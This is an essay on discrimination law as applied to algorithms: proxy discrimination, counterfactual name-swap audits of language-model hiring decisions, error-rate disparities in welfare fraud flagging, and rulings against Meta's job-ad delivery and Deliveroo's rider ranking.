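Courts dealt with such substitutes long before machine learning. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for that reason, even though most women who apply for jobs are not pregnant. The pool case, *James*, follows the same pattern. The council based its rule on pension age, not sex, but every man aged 60 to 64 paid and no woman of that age did.

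British judges require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the attribute. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, although not everyone with the attribute has to be disadvantaged. The EU court is less strict. In *Hay* (2013), discussed in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024), a French bank's collective agreement gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married, but not to those who entered a civil partnership. Many civil partnerships were between people of opposite sexes, so the rule also disadvantaged many straight employees. The court still found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation, because same-sex couples could not marry at the time.

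The court drew a fine distinction between two cases it decided together in 2021. In *WABE*, an employer banned all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The court did not regard this as direct discrimination, since the ban applied to every belief. In *Müller*, the employer banned only large, conspicuous signs. The court thought this could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone with a large political badge. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), by contrast, the court held that country of birth is not inseparable from ethnic origin, because one cannot assume that each country has only one ethnic group.

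Weerts and colleagues see the same pattern in most of these decisions. The man at the pool would have reached pension age but for his sex, and the gay employee in *Hay* could have married but for his sexual orientation. They infer that discrimination is direct only if the link between the proxy and the protected ground is deterministic, and indirect if the link is merely probable. No court has stated this rule, and they acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent. Parviainen thinks the result may also depend on the share of disadvantaged people who belong to the protected group.

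These readings diverge on a real CV-screening system. Auditors found that it treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two strongest signs of good performance. Parviainen argues that the name is inseparable from sex, because a preference for it excludes practically all women, but that lacrosse probably is not, since some women play it. Under the British test, the name would presumably not be inseparable from sex either, because nearly all men are also called something else. Parviainen's reading has the awkward consequence that every woman who applied would have a claim for direct discrimination, but a man called Peter would have none, although he lost the same points for the same reason.

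### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts and colleagues turn the doctrine into two tests that an expert can apply to a model. The first, *proxy capacity*, is whether an input, or a combination of inputs, is inseparable from a protected ground. The second, *proxy use*, is whether the model relies on that input in a way that leaves someone worse off. Both tests must be met. Photographs of faces usually reveal skin colour, so they can stand in for race, but a model trained on them does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

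They demonstrate the first test on a well-known set of records about 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, measuring how much each item reveals about a person's sex on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the two are interchangeable). The highest value was only 0.271, for the person's relationship to the head of the household. But all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 recorded as wives were women. The overall value was low because other categories, such as "own child", contain both sexes. Deleting the column for sex would therefore remove almost no information about the sex of people recorded as husbands or wives.

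A perfect match in the data does not always show that two attributes are inseparable. All 23 people in the same records who were born in Laos were listed as Asian or Pacific Islander. But the number is small, and it is not obvious that they would have been born elsewhere if their race had been different. Given the judgment in *Jyske Finans*, Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept country of birth as inseparable from race.

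Sometimes several inputs together act as a proxy. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year and then became mixed. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but everyone above a certain age who attended the school is a man. Weerts and colleagues suggest looking for such combinations by training a second model to predict sex from the other inputs and seeing how well it does. The second model should be the same type as the one in use, so that it can detect the same kinds of patterns. They warn that searching through enough combinations will turn up some that match a protected group by chance.

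The expert tests for proxy use by changing the proxy and observing the score. If replacing "wife" with "husband" turns a rejection into an approval, the claimant has good evidence. The method is harder to use with photographs, since it needs pairs of images that differ only in skin colour. The tests are meant to identify the clearest cases, and a model that passes both may still discriminate directly in some other way.

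### When a model pieces the attribute together

A model can often infer someone's sex or ethnicity even if no single input is close to inseparable from it. Suppose half the applicants for a job are women, and five details in a CV are each twice as common among women as among men. Suppose also that the details occur independently of one another within each sex. An applicant with one of these details has only a two in three chance of being a woman. For an applicant with all five, the odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If the company's old files favour men, a model trained on them can mark down a woman with all five details almost as reliably as if it had a column for sex. But many men have each of the details, so none is close to inseparable from sex, and *Dekker* and *James* do not help her much.

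Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that a model trained on biased decisions can discriminate directly. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) summarises their reasoning. A manager discriminates directly if an employee's sex affects a decision, even if the manager does not realise it. Suppose such a manager has spent years promoting men ahead of equally good women, and the company trains a model on those promotions. The model will give weight to whatever the promoted people had in common, such as speaking slowly, using active verbs or playing certain sports. The scholars consider this equivalent to the manager's implicit bias and conclude that the law must treat it the same way.

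*CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district, gives them some support. The height of a meter is neutral on its face, but the EU court said that there would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined where the meters were put. Parviainen suggests that a claimant could use this reasoning against a language model whose proxies nobody can identify. The claimant would have to show that the protected ground influenced the result, but would not have to identify the input responsible.

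Most European scholars disagree and regard discrimination by proxy as indirect. Zuiderveen Borgesius expects accidental indirect discrimination to be more common in AI decisions than intentional discrimination. On the majority view, a learned correlation is a neutral criterion because the model applies it to everyone. Men and women who speak quickly lose the same points, and women who speak slowly gain them. The scores do not come from an opinion about women that could count as the reason for the treatment. There is also a practical worry that if any correlation with a protected ground were enough for direct discrimination, employers could hardly justify any criterion, and the separate category of indirect discrimination would have little purpose.

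The American scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Weerts and colleagues discuss, distinguish proxies by why they predict an outcome, although they apply this distinction to disparate impact. Suppose women drive more safely than men and are more likely to work part-time. An insurer's model may then use part-time work to predict fewer accidents, and the proxy works only because it stands in for sex. Now suppose better-educated people have larger vocabularies and are less likely to be religious. If a hiring model rewards vocabulary, religious applicants will do worse on average, but vocabulary predicts good work because of education and would do so even if religion had no connection with education.

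In the promotion model, this distinction supports Adams-Prassl and his co-authors where the training data record human judgments. If slow speech predicts promotion only because managers promoted men, its predictive power comes from the managers' bias. Their argument is weaker where the model predicts something more objective, such as sales. But Kelly-Lyth admits that even sales figures can be misleading, because clients may prefer to buy from men. EU law does not accept clients' preferences as an excuse for discrimination.

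The argument implies that two employers could use models with identical weights, one trained on biased promotions and the other on a fair test of skill, and only the first would discriminate directly. A human rule can also be lawful or unlawful depending on why someone adopted it, as in *CHEZ*. A claimant would, however, need to know a lot about the training data. All three scholars also co-authored the later paper by Weerts, which leaves this form of discrimination aside because judges identify it intuitively and have developed no clear test that could be transferred to a machine. Their argument has a reasonable basis in existing law, but an auditor could not yet apply it.

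### Changing only the attribute

Many of these tests rely on a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if one thing had been different. In its simplest form, the test changes only the attribute and compares the results:

effect of the attribute = score(attribute A, same file) − score(attribute B, same file)

British courts often similarly ask whether a claimant would have been treated better "but for" the protected ground, though they do not treat the answer as conclusive. For the man in the Finnish case, the answer was clearly yes. The test can also detect discrimination that does not show up in averages, as in the earlier example of a bank that deducts points for being a woman.

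Changing the attribute is much less informative when it is not an input. In the website example, changing a customer's mother tongue would have no effect, because the model no longer uses it. The auditor also has to change other details, and it is not obvious which ones. Suppose a woman's CV lists a girls' school, the captaincy of a women's football team and a two-year break to look after a child. If the auditor changes only her first name to a man's, the result is a CV that almost no man would have. If the auditor rewrites everything that might have been different, the man in the new CV may have two more years of experience, and his higher score may partly reflect that.

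Weerts and colleagues give a similar example about programmers. A hiring model gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a lot to years of programming experience. Changing only the subject to computer science hardly affects the score. But computer science students start programming earlier than others, so if the auditor also adjusts the applicant's experience to match the new degree, the score rises considerably. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures only the direct effect of the degree subject, while the second includes its effect through experience.

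Some critics reject the idea of changing race while everything else stays the same, because nobody can change a person's race to check the prediction. They also object to treating race as a simple category, separate from the rest of a person's life, when it is partly made up of where people grow up, which schools they attend and how others treat them. Defenders reply that auditors who use the method must at least specify which cause they are testing. Courts still use imaginary comparators.

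If changing a single marker of sex or race changes the decision, the simple test gives strong evidence of a causal link. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence against a link, because the attribute may still affect the decision through the rest of the file.

### Name-swap audits of language models

Language models suit this kind of test because an auditor can change the name on a CV and leave the rest of the text as it is. Economists did the same with human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names.

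Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each one. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs. For thirteen of the models, they also compared male and female names, using 48,048 pairs per model.

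The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, or about 21 extra interviews per 1,000 applicants. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, though for two of these the difference was small enough to be a chance result of testing so many models, and four showed no significant difference. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The results for sex were similar, as six of the models show:

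| Model | Race: favoured names and gap in points | Sex: favoured names and gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Male, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Female, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Female, 2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | No significant gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Female, 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

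Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias after the initial training first overcorrected it and then brought the models closer to neutral. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. The set-up was also artificial, because the models had to answer in one word, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models, and a real employer would give different instructions. Names are imperfect markers of race, since a distinctively Black name may also suggest social class.

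The average gap understates how often a name changed the result. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, so only one of two otherwise identical candidates got an interview. The gap of 3.01 points implies that this was the candidate with the Black name in roughly 2,180 pairs and the candidate with the white name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may not be due to race, because two white names might also have produced different answers, and the audit did not compare such pairs.

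An employer cannot defend a biased algorithm under European law by showing that it favours women or Black applicants. Sargeant and Magnusson quote a British Supreme Court judgment according to which a policy that directly favours one racial group discriminates against everyone outside it. Human rights law allows some corrective measures, but an employer that does not know which groups its software favours can hardly claim to have adopted one. Gao and colleagues also regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

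Employers may also use a language model only to summarise applications and leave the decision to a person. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs that differed only in the names, which signalled race and gender. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language changed slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. The effect was greater in open-source models.

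The researchers then had a language model make hiring decisions from the summaries. The changes in wording made the results less stable in both directions but did not consistently harm one group, so an ordinary fairness audit might not detect the effect. This is a difficult case for the law on direct discrimination. A rejected applicant might prove that she would have got the job under another name. But if as many people from her ethnic group gained from their names as lost, she would have trouble proving that her ethnicity was the reason.

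## When the same rule falls harder on one group

A claimant who cannot prove that her ethnicity was a reason for a decision may still be able to show that the rule behind it disadvantages her ethnic group. The EU's equality directives call this indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the decision-maker can objectively justify it. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the directives use similar definitions, although non-discrimination law in the EU is only partly harmonised.

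The claimant does not need to know how a model produced its scores, which helps if nobody outside the company can inspect it. But the decision-maker has a much wider defence than in a direct discrimination case, because any legitimate aim can justify the rule if the means are appropriate and necessary.

### From Griggs to D.H.

The idea comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company in North Carolina reserved its better jobs for people with a high school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The US Supreme Court held that they violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, regardless of the company's intent. In the 1980s the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to rules that disadvantaged part-time workers,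 most of whom were women.

The European Court of Human Rights was slower. In *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), it accepted that a general policy with disproportionately harmful effects on one group might be discriminatory, but did not think statistics alone could prove this. It went further in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), in which eighteen Roma from Ostrava complained that the authorities had put them in special schools for children with learning disabilities. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Litigation Briefing* (2009), Roma children in Ostrava were 27 times more likely than other children to attend such a school in 1999. They made up about 2% of the city's primary-school pupils but 56% of the pupils in its special schools.

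Czech law did not mention Roma. Head teachers assigned children to special schools on the basis of psychological tests, with the parents' consent. As with a risk score, every child faced the same procedure and an official acted on the result. But nobody had adapted the tests to Roma children, and the case summary *DH v Czech Republic* records that children of average or above-average intellect often ended up in special schools because of the tests.

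A smaller panel of judges rejected the complaint in 2006 by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by 13 votes to four and found a breach of Article 14 together with the right to education. According to the European Roma Rights Centre's *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic*, the Grand Chamber also held that once applicants establish a presumption that a practice has a discriminatory effect, the state must rebut it, and that nobody can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination. The parents' consent therefore did not help the government.

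The judges reasoned that the system had a disproportionately prejudicial effect on Roma and that the applicants, as Roma, had necessarily suffered the same discrimination, so they did not examine each applicant's test results. One of the dissenters, Judge Borrego Borrego, objected that the majority had assessed a social situation instead of the individual cases. The judgment did not end the practice it condemned. The European Commission's *European equality law review* (2025) reports that in October 2024 the Commission sent Czechia another formal notice because its recent measures had not effectively ended the segregation of Roma pupils.

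### Who gets flagged

The effect in *D.H.* was so large that the judges had little need to worry about how to measure it, but in a case about a statistical model, the outcome can depend on which measure is used.

Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 10,000 people and uses a model to flag 1,000 of them for investigation. The model applies the same scoring formula and threshold to everyone. Group A is an ethnic minority, and group B is everyone else. Suppose also that the agency later finds out exactly whom it overpaid.

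| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Overpaid | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged | 400 | 600 |
| Flagged and overpaid | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged but not overpaid | 280 | 360 |
| Flag rate (share of recipients flagged) | 20% | 7.5% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 30% | 40% |
| Detection rate (share of overpaid people flagged) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (share of correctly paid people flagged) | 15.6% | 4.7% |

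The agency can truthfully say that the model finds the same share of overpayments in both groups. A lawyer for group A can just as truthfully reply that correctly paid people in that group are more than three times as likely to face an investigation as correctly paid people in group B.

A flag is weaker evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B, because seven in ten of group A's flags are wrong. The model may be overestimating group A's risk. But accurate scores can produce the same gap in precision if most flagged members of group A are just above the threshold and those in group B are far above it.

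The directives do not specify which figure measures a "particular disadvantage". In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, under which a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Here, 80% of group A and 92.5% of group B avoid a flag. The ratio between these rates is 86%, so the model would pass this test, yet members of group A are 2.7 times as likely to be flagged. The false positive rate is probably the best measure here, because it compares people in the same situation, those whom the agency had paid correctly.

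### A gap that better modelling cannot close

Now suppose the developers improve the model until 40% of its flags in group A are correct, the same as in group B, while it still finds 60% of the overpayments. It then has to flag 300 people to find 120 who were overpaid, so 180 are false positives. That is 10% of the 1,800 correctly paid people in group A, still about twice the rate in group B.

The reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of a group that the agency has overpaid. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *pN* × detection rate. Each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, which is 1.5 if precision is 40%. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people whom the agency paid correctly gives:

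false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

The false positive rate is (0.10 / 0.90) × 1.5 × 0.60 = 10% for group A and (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.5 × 0.60 = 4.7% for group B. If precision and detection are the same in both groups but prevalence is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false accusations or finds nobody. Even a perfect model would flag 10% of group A and 5% of group B.

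The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) showed that an instrument without predictive bias produces such differences when groups reoffend at different rates. The later version (2017) describes data in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and detection rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

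An agency could still equalise the false positive rates if it accepted finding fewer overpayments. If precision stayed at 40%, lowering group A's rate to 4.7% would mean finding only about 57 of the 200 overpayments in that group. Alternatively, the agency could draw 1,000 names at random, which would flag 10% of the correctly paid people in each group and find about 60 overpayments instead of 360. Correctly paid people in group A would be no better off than under the improved model, which also flags 10% of them, and the rates would be equal only because more correctly paid people in group B were flagged.

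A court can divide the original model's 280 false positives into three parts. About 85 would remain if group A had group B's false positive rate, about 95 more result from the difference in prevalence, and 100 result from the lower precision. The 95 do not show that the developers made a mistake, but the 100 give the claimant a reason to ask whether a better model was available.

However, the 95 are still a disadvantage that the agency's practice causes, and the legal definition does not require a mistake. A different policy may reduce a disparity that no model could remove. The agency decides how many people to flag and what happens to them, and a flag that leads to a phone call does much less damage than one that stops a payment. Chouldechova makes a similar point about sentencing, where an instrument without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact if judges punish high-risk defendants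 more severely. Whether the model's accuracy excuses the remaining disparity is a question of justification.

The agency must also prove the difference in prevalence before relying on the identity. If the figures of 10% and 5% come from old investigations that focused on group A, the real shares could be equal, and the agency could not use the arithmetic as an excuse. Even a real difference may have an innocent cause. People with irregular working hours are more likely to be overpaid because their income changes every month, and an overpayment can be the agency's own error.

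### Job advertisements on Facebook

The best-known European decisions on indirect discrimination by an algorithm concern who sees a job advertisement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* describes how the campaign group Global Witness ran advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in France and the Netherlands in early 2023, for two days at a time. In the Netherlands, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for a mechanic were men, and 97% of those who saw one for a receptionist were women, according to a notice by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

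Global Witness found the same pattern in six countries. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* gives the combined figures as an audience of 91% men for mechanic jobs and 79% women for pre-school jobs. The experiment was small, but the direction of the skew changed with the job, which suggests that the content of the advertisement made the difference. An innocent cause, such as more men being online on a particular day, would have skewed the audience for every advertisement in the same direction.

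Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that assesses discrimination complaints. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* sets out the reasoning. Showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in how it shows them. The experiment raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. Meta also had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any stereotyping it found, and did not show that it had done so.

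The complaint concerned how Facebook chose which eligible users saw an advertisement. Meta's public defence, that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex, does not answer this. In an earlier British test, Global Witness had also traced the skew to Facebook's choice among eligible users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from what users click on, so it can reinforce their existing habits.

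The Institute's reason for calling this discrimination indirect is unclear. Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use a user's sex as a data point. In guidance for employers published under its Dutch name, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Institute classes selection on sex itself as direct discrimination, which the law rarely allows. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, describes the case as one of proxies, in which the algorithm seems to have avoided sensitive data, but this does not fit well with Meta's acknowledgement. The more likely explanation is that the complainants could measure the audience but could not see inside the algorithm, and a finding of indirect discrimination requires proof only of the effect.

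The ruling is not binding. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further, and that the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker thought the ruling could lead to fines from the data protection regulator. Meta declined to comment.

France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, issued the next decision on 10 October 2025. It ruled on a complaint by two women's organisations, which also relied on the Global Witness experiments. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes its finding that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination. "Because of" would normally suggest direct discrimination, so the French decision leaves the classification as unclear as the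 Dutch one. The watchdog gave Meta three months to make its job advertising non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Meta already had a way to even out audiences. In 2022 it settled a US Department of Justice lawsuit alleging discrimination in housing advertisements. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the system Meta promised to introduce for housing, employment and credit advertisements. If men make up a larger share of the people who have seen an advertisement than of those eligible to see it, the system changes its bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. This is equivalent to equalising flag rates in the benefits example. Meta did not introduce the same changes worldwide, which makes it harder to argue that the disparity in Europe was unavoidable.

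### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

A disparity can also come from a simple rule that involves no prediction. Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary ranked its food couriers by reliability and let those with better scores choose their shifts first. Couriers generally lost points if they missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead. On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system was indirect discrimination, because it penalised couriers who went on strike in the same way as those who did not turn up for other reasons. Italian law protects personal beliefs, and the court counted trade union activity among them. It ordered the company to pay €50,000 to the unions that brought the case.

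Anyone could see from the rule itself that strikers would lose points, so the court did not need audience figures or error rates. Deliveroo made exceptions for a few reasons, such as a technical fault in its app, so it could have made one for strikes.

### Is an unequal effect a violation in itself?

An unequal effect does not always violate the right to non-discrimination, because the law exempts differences with an objective and reasonable justification. The dispute is about neutral rules that unintentionally burden one group more than others, when the decision-maker cannot justify the difference. Supporters of substantive equality, who judge a rule by its effects on people's lives, say that such a rule violates the right. Supporters of formal equality think the right only requires decision-makers to apply the same rules to everyone and ignore protected attributes.

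The first argument for substantive equality is that a rule can do the same harm with or without prejudice behind it. A Roma child of normal ability who spends nine years in a special school loses the same education whether officials were prejudiced or merely used the wrong test. Neutral rules also tend to suit the people their authors had in mind. Deliveroo's cancellation rule, for example, suited couriers who could always work the shifts they had booked.

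Machine learning strengthens this argument. Kgomosotho points out that protected attributes help to predict people's futures because past and present discrimination has given groups unequal starting points. If the law prohibited only intentional discrimination and the explicit use of protected attributes, a company could delete the attribute, keep its proxies and lawfully reproduce an old pattern of exclusion.

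There is also a serious argument for formal equality, which is that a human right belongs to an individual, while a disparity is a fact about a group. In the benefits example, the agency wrongly flags 280 people in group A, about 195 more than it would at group B's rate. No one can identify the extra 195, because each of the 280 was flagged for reasons that would have led to the same flag in group B. The Strasbourg judges avoided this problem in *D.H.* by treating every applicant as a victim, which is reasonable if the test was unsuitable for all Roma children. That approach is less convincing for someone whom an accurate model flagged because of a real discrepancy in her file.

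Trying to remove a disparity can also be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough, and it feared a lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had passed, most of them white. If a welfare agency set a higher threshold for group A to equalise false positive rates, it would be treating people differently by ethnicity, and members of group B with the same scores could complain of direct discrimination.

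But decision-makers can often reduce a disparity without sorting people by ethnicity. Czech schools could have used better tests, and Deliveroo could have asked why a courier had cancelled. The Dutch Institute's duty of care also partly answers the objection about individuals, because it concerns what a company does. If a company knows its rule burdens one group, has no good reason for the rule and keeps it anyway, it is making a choice about those people, even if it did not set out to harm them. That choice is a good reason to count the effect as a violation of their rights. This argument is weaker for the first days of a new system, before anyone could have known about the effect, and the law's lack of a fault requirement is harder to defend there as a matter of individual rights.

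To cover indirect discrimination, premise 2 has to include practices that put a group at a disadvantage, as well as those that treat people worse "because of" a protected ground. Premise 3 then matters more, because a company whose neutral rule has unequal effects may have a complete defence, while one that openly scores people by sex has little left to argue.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

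The US government adopted the formal view in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He argued that this liability creates an almost insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, so employers must take race into account to protect themselves. This is the problem in *Ricci*. But the argument overstates the law, because an employer can defend a practice that is necessary for the job.

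In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). Such charges can involve algorithms. In 2022 Real Women in Trucking complained to the Commission that Facebook showed some advertisements for jobs such as truck driving to audiences that were up to 99% male. Kgomosotho reported in 2025 that the Commission was still investigating. The new instruction would cover the complaint to the extent that it relied on unequal effects alone.

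In December 2025 the Department of Justice amended its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The old rules had also banned methods of administration with a discriminatory effect. Saul Ewing's *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the department considered the old rules "in considerable tension" with both the statute and the Constitution.

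Other departments followed in 2026. The Department of the Interior changed its rules in May, according to a tracker by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did so in June, citing lower compliance costs among its reasons. The Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The U.S. Department of Education (2026) followed on 24 July. The health department acted the same day, without inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

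If the welfare agency in the example were American and received federal money, these departments could no longer act against it under Title VI solely because of its false positive rates. The people it wrongly flagged could not have sued under the old rules either, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could enforce them, as the National Law Review explains.

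Employment law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A president can stop federal agencies from enforcing that provision but cannot repeal it, so workers can still sue their employers. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but the housing department has proposed withdrawing its own rules on them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar proposal for credit in November 2025, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*.

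The United States is still bound by the Covenant and the convention on racial discrimination, both of which it has ratified. The convention's definition of discrimination covers effects as well as purposes. But the United States ratified both treaties on the condition that they would not be directly enforceable in American courts, so someone whom an algorithm disadvantages there has to find a domestic law to rely on.

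State and local law may provide a way to challenge this kind of discrimination. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., that accuses Meta of racial segregation in how it delivers education advertisements. The claimants rely on local anti-discrimination and consumer protection law, and the court described the alleged conduct as "archetypal" discrimination. Brody expects state attorneys general to be able to use consumer protection law in the same way while federal agencies withdraw.

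## What justifies a difference in treatment

Premise 3 is that no objective and reasonable justification exists, but the claimant does not have to prove it. Once the claimant has shown a difference in treatment, the European Court of Human Rights expects the government to justify it. EU law shifts the burden in a similar way when a claimant shows that an employer's rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

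### Aim, suitability, necessity and balance

A justification has four parts. The decision-maker must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must help to achieve it (suitability). There must be no alternative that works as well and does less harm (necessity), and the benefit must justify the harm to the people affected (balance). The EU directives require means that are "appropriate and necessary", and Kelly-Lyth treats balance as part of necessity. The Strasbourg Court has only two formal steps, a legitimate aim and a reasonable relationship of proportionality between the means and the aim, but it considers much the same factors.

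Most decision-makers can name a legitimate aim. The Strasbourg Court has accepted national security, environmental protection and the rehabilitation of young offenders, and a welfare agency could easily cite the recovery of overpayments. Convenience is a weaker reason. In *Darby v. Sweden* (1990), Sweden reserved an exemption from church tax for registered residents, partly because including other people would have complicated the procedure, and the Court found no legitimate aim. EU law does not accept cost savings alone, so an employer who replaces recruiters with software cannot justify a difference in treatment only by the salaries it saves.

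A legitimate aim does not justify a difference in treatment if the measure does little to achieve it. Turkey required married women to take their husband's surname and argued that this preserved family unity. In *Ünal Tekeli v. Turkey* (2004), the Court saw no link between family unity and requiring couples to share the husband's surname. A difference in treatment based on a fraud model that found no more fraud than random selection would be unjustified for the same reason.

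The results of weighing necessity and balance are harder to predict. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Court acknowledged that a ban on covering the face in public had specific negative effects on Muslim women who wanted to wear a full veil, but still considered the ban justified. Sometimes a measure is acceptable only with safeguards. According to *Oršuš and Others v. Croatia* (2010), schools may temporarily teach children in separate classes if the children do not know the language of instruction well enough, but must have appropriate safeguards if this affects only or mainly one ethnic group.

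### Stricter scrutiny for some grounds

How strictly the Strasbourg Court applies the test depends on the subject and the ground. It generally respects national choices in social and economic policy, including welfare, unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It is much less deferential about differences based on sex or sexual orientation, which usually require very weighty reasons. It is stricter still about ethnic origin. In *D.H.* and later cases it held that a difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnic origin cannot be justified in a modern democratic society.

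The Court's wording allows two readings of "decisive" in a scoring system. Suppose a fraud model adds five points for foreign origin, and the agency investigates everyone who scores at least 60. A woman with 57 other points is investigated only because of her origin, while a man of foreign origin with 75 other points would be investigated anyway. A court looking at individual results would find origin decisive only for the woman, but one looking at the rule could find it decisive for both, because everyone of foreign origin starts five points closer to an investigation.

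As *Oršuš* shows, the Court does not apply this near-absolute rule to neutral measures that burden one ethnic group more than others. A state can therefore try to justify a model that contains no information about ethnicity.

In EU law, the defences depend more on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect than on the protected ground. Direct discrimination has few exceptions, which include some differences in treatment by age at work. Dutch guidance on algorithms in PrivacyWeb's *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) therefore treats using sex as a variable as unlawful unless a statutory exception applies. It advises organisations to leave out any criterion that is itself a protected ground.

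Article 14 of the European Convention has no closed list of exceptions, so a state may try to justify even a law that openly distinguishes between men and women, although it will rarely have the very weighty reasons the Court requires. For ethnic origin, the two systems lead to almost the same result.

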